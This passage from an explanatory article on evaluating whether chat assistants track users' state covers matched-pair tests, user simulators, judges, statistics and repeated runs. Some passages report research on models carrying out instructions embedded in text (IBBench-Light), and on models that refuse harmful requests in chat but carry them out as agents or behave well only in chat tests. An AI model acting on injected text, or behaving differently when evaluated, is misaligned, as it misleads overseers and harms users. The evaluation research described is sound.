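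A simulator can also express its state clearly and still make unrealistic decisions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) recommends comparing simulated and real users within each outcome group, because an overall average can hide errors. Suppose equal numbers of real customers buy and don't buy, and 80% of the buyers show interest halfway through, compared with 20% of the non-buyers. A simulator in which half of each group shows interest would match the overall average of 50%, but interest would not predict who buys.

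Giving a user simulator less freedom can make it more reliable. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model interprets the assistant's last reply, fixed rules decide what the user does next, and a language model then words the message. The researchers checked 40 scenarios by hand and found that this simulator revealed the necessary facts and asked the final question much more reliably than a model that received the whole scenario and chose what to say. That model often ended the conversation too early.

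### Build matched pairs

The main test uses pairs of conversations that end with the same message but call for different replies. For example, one conversation might be with the woman who dreaded an offer and the other with a woman who longed for it. A model passes only if it gets both replies right.

On such pairs, a model that always sends condolences gets one item in each pair right, so it scores 50% by item and 0% by pair. A model that picks between the two right replies at random averages 50% by item and 25% by pair. A model that is right on 75% of items could be right on anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs.

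*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) applied this standard to dialogues in which a user mentions two values for a requirement. Both dialogues in a pair contained the same two values, and only a closing cue showed which one now applied. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly in both dialogues for 2.7% of pairs. Random choice would be expected to give 25%, so the model probably favoured the same value in both. The best of the eight models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached 72.1%. The most recently mentioned value was the wrong choice in half of the test items, so always picking it would not work.

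It's worth reporting how many pairs a model gets fully right, half right and fully wrong. *IBBench-Light* (2026) does this for pairs in which a model should carry out an instruction found in a text in one case and only process it as text in the other. A Qwen model got both members right in 97 of 144 pairs and one right in the other 47. A Phi model carried out the instruction by mistake in 15 cases, the same number as Qwen, but got both members right in only two pairs. How often a model avoids the obvious error is therefore a poor measure of how often it gives the right reply. In the job example, a model that never consoles the woman who dreaded an offer may still fail to help her.

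A second set of pairs should differ only in irrelevant wording, to test the other half of observable tracking. The always-consoling model passes all of these pairs, so they are useful only alongside the first set. Replies also vary when a model receives the same text twice, and the experimenter needs to measure that variation for comparison. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) scores consistency across paraphrases and agreement across repeated runs separately.

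The assistant's earlier messages also need care, because if another model wrote them, the test partly measures that model. Chen, Li and colleagues took scenarios that one model passed and another failed, and gave the second model the first one's conversation up to the final reply. This turned 62.5% of the failures into passes. Giving a model that had passed the conversation of one that had failed turned 60.4% of passes into failures. When a model received its own earlier conversation, none of the results changed.

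An experimenter can avoid borrowed replies by scripting the user's messages and letting each model write its own replies. But scripted messages don't respond to what the assistant says, and they may reveal the state too plainly. In the same study, models passed 43.5% of conversations with scripted messages and 36.5% with users who reacted to the models' replies. Running some pairs in each form would show whether the choice affects the ranking of models.

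### Score the reply, the report and the use of the state

The experimenter needs three scores from each conversation, and different judges should provide them:

- *Output quality.* People or a language model rate the reply, for example from 1 to 10, without seeing the recorded state.
- *State report.* In a separate copy of the conversation, the model answers a direct question about what the user wanted. A program compares the answer with the recorded state.
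- *State use.* A second judge sees the reply alongside both histories, in random order, and says which user it suits. An all-purpose reply suits both equally and counts as a failure, since the experimenter chose pairs that need different replies.

Testers should ask for the state report in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking can affect the reply that follows. The report should count only if the conversation supports it. *MedConceal* (2026), a test in which a clinician or model tries to discover a patient's hidden concerns, gives credit for naming a concern only when the patient has said something that reveals it. It separately flags correct answers as guesses when the patient revealed nothing. Without following the conversation, a model might correctly guess that someone who applied to her father's firm felt pressured.

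Language models judge replies more reliably when they have less to decide. In *TurnFlow*, a language model only records whether a reply contains certain claims or decisions, and fixed rules turn this record into a pass or fail. When a different model did the recording, 92% to 96% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the recording models agreed with people in 88% to 90% of cases.

A second judge should also check both the passes and the failures given by the first. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that are easy for people, and Claude Fable 5.2 to review the answers marked wrong. Claude judged only about 3% of those to be possibly correct. The review left out the answers marked right, so it could not show how often the grader accepted wrong answers.

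### Compare two models

Suppose two models reply to the 200 invented pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply quality | 8.6 out of 10 | 8.1 out of 10 |
| Both members right | 104 pairs (52%) | 156 pairs (78%) |

A developer who looked only at quality would choose model A, although model B adapts to the user much more often. The difference between their pair scores is 26 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the margin of error for a 95% interval is

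1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.09

The interval therefore runs from about 17 to 35 points. But the models answered the same pairs, so their results probably aren't independent. Suppose both are right on 92 pairs, only A on 12, only B on 64, and neither on 32. The calculation can then use the 76 pairs on which they differ:

1.96 × √(76 − (64 − 12)² / 200) / 200 = 0.08

The margin shrinks slightly, to about 8 points. It would grow if many pairs were variations on a few stories, because a model that misreads one version is likely to misread the others. In *IBBench-Light*, for example, the Qwen model beat the Mistral model by 25.7 points on 144 pairs, almost the same gap as in the invented example. But the pairs came from only 12 base texts, and an interval that accounts for this runs from 3.5 to 46.5 points. An experimenter should therefore write many different stories before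 adding more versions of each.

Results also depend on the kinds of situation a test includes. All nine models tested in *TurnFlow* passed 87% to 96% of scenarios that required keeping track of changing details, but they averaged 25% when the user's requests had gradually outgrown what was feasible. In one such scenario, a beginner's stock list in Excel grows to include barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and the user asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. One model identified how complex the project had become but still supplied the plan. A test with only scenarios about changing details would have missed this failure. The right answers here depend on the researchers' view of when an assistant should object. Their audit accepted 87 of 100 scenarios on all three criteria.

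### Why asking a model what it would do is not enough

It would be easier to describe the woman's situation and ask the model how it would reply. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues against relying on this kind of test in safety research, where researchers describe a situation, ask a model what it would do, and draw conclusions about how an AI agent would behave. One such test tells a model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

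They identify four differences between answering such a question and acting:

1. *Input.* A questionnaire states the important facts in a few sentences. An agent may have to find them in an email that arrives among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
2. *Output.* A questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent has to think of an action and carry it out with tools, often in many small steps that look harmless individually.
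3. *Interaction.* A questionnaire normally ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
4. *Processing.* The software around an agent gives it memory, instructions and prompts to plan, all of which can change what the model does.

Some evidence suggests that these differences affect behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another study, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and accept that a well-designed questionnaire may validly predict behaviour in chat.

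That concession matters here because a chat assistant acts by writing text, so an experimenter can collect the reply it would send. Asking the assistant directly what the user wants is still a useful measure of state report, but it can't replace a test of state use. If the assistant can send the email to the woman's father, the experimenter should give it a simulated mailbox and see what it sends.

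Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest checking a test on models known to have the trait it should detect. This is easy with matched pairs. If we delete the messages that reveal what the woman wanted, the two conversations become identical, and no model should get both right more often than chance. If a model still scores well, either something else in the material must reveal the answer or the judge is too lenient.

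### Supply, remove and swap the state

When a model gets a pair wrong, the experimenter can repeat it with the oracle state added to the final message. As with GPT 5.5's database queries, this may recover only part of the loss. Together with the state report, it narrows down where the failure lies:

| State report | Reply | Reply with oracle state | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lost track of the state |
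| Right | Wrong | Right | The model had the state but didn't apply it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't turn the state into a suitable reply |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reply was lucky, or the report understates what the model tracked |

The same addition should also go into conversations the model already handled well, to check that it doesn't cause new errors. Chen, Li and colleagues included such a check when they put all of a user's facts and the final request into one message. Many scenarios that a model had consistently failed became solvable, while those it had consistently passed were largely unaffected.

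Dokme and Heck combined a probe with the model's output probabilities to locate failures more precisely. They examined 687 cases in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model left a user's requirement out of a database search. In 230, the probe found no sign that the model was treating the requirement as active. In 38, the probe indicated that the requirement was active, but the output probabilities favored the wrong value. In 197, the model left the requirement out even though it was active and the probabilities did not favor a wrong value. The remaining 222 were unclear.

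Removing or swapping the state tests the opposite question, whether a right action depended on it. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026), a model reads about an event and chooses one of six actions, such as picking option A, vetoing or deferring. Jia changes either the fact that should decide the action or an irrelevant cue. The right action is fixed in advance and hidden from the model. The score is

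P(right action | decisive fact changed) − P(action changed | only an irrelevant cue changed)

A model that never changes its action scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that switches to the new action no matter which fact changed scores 1 − 1 = 0. To score close to 1, a model must switch when the decisive fact changes and keep its original action when other facts change.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, chose the right action every time when they received either the full state or the decisive fact alone. They were right 3.3% of the time with only the surrounding context and 20.8% of the time with only information about which actions were usual. These differences are so large partly because the decisive fact included the code for the right action, so the models only had to copy it. A user who says she applied to please her father gives an assistant much less explicit guidance.

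Removal also has to be thorough. When Jia removed all the decisive information, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. An earlier, partial removal had lowered accuracy by an average of only 4.1 points across four models. From that result alone, one might have concluded that the models barely used the state.

In the swapped condition, the prompt contained the decisive field from a different event. GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong field 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. A simple check that the field belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3%. An assistant with a shared memory could fail in the same way if it acted on notes about another person.

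Jia also tested whether such scores predict performance on more realistic work. Six models had to identify which file needed changing for each of 300 real software problems. Existing measures, including the model's confidence and how consistently it answered, predicted success with an AUC of 0.873. Adding the new score raised the AUC to 0.935. The models only had to find the file, so the result doesn't show that the score predicts whether they can fix the problem.

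Jia uses "causal" to mean that the experimenter changed the prompt and the action changed with it. The term does not describe the mechanism inside the model, and matched pairs don't identify that mechanism either. A model that passes them shows observable tracking in the situations they cover, but it could be keeping a running record of the user, searching the earlier messages when it needs them, or applying a separate rule for each kind of disappointment.

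Probes of a model's internal state can also disagree with its behaviour. In Dokme and Heck's dialogues, a probe at the point where the model was about to act identified which of two values applied in only 51% to 59% of cases, hardly better than guessing, even for models that got most pairs right. Intervening was more informative. When the researchers blocked later parts of the text from drawing on the place where the user had stated a value, the models' accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length changed almost nothing. The models were therefore using the original mention, which the pair scores alone could not have shown.

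### Repeat the runs

A model may answer a pair correctly once and fail the next time. Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency with 136 families of four closely related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each of the 544 questions six times on 18 recent models. If a model is right in *c* of the six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

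C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or 33%. Yet it is certain to be right at least once in four runs, since it failed only once. To score a family, the researchers multiply the figures for its four questions, which gives the chance that 16 answers are all right. These are the results for five of the models:

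| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right in only some runs. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions, so a test with a single wording would often have missed the problem.

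These figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the errors also involved reading images. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody tried the same question more than once, so there is no human score for the strictest standard.

Repeated runs can separate models that score the same on a single run of matched pairs. Suppose one model has an independent 90% chance of getting each member of a pair right on each run. It gets both members right in 0.9² = 81% of pairs on one run, but it gets both right on all four of four runs in only 0.9⁸ = 43% of pairs. Another model always gets the same 81% of pairs right and always fails the rest, so it scores 81% on both measures. The first model can handle every user but makes occasional errors,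 while the second misreads certain users every time. The experimenter should report both the single-run and the all-runs score, using the settings that real users get, since always choosing the most probable text would hide the first model's inconsistency. The margin of error should depend on the number of different conversations, because repeating a conversation adds no evidence about other users.
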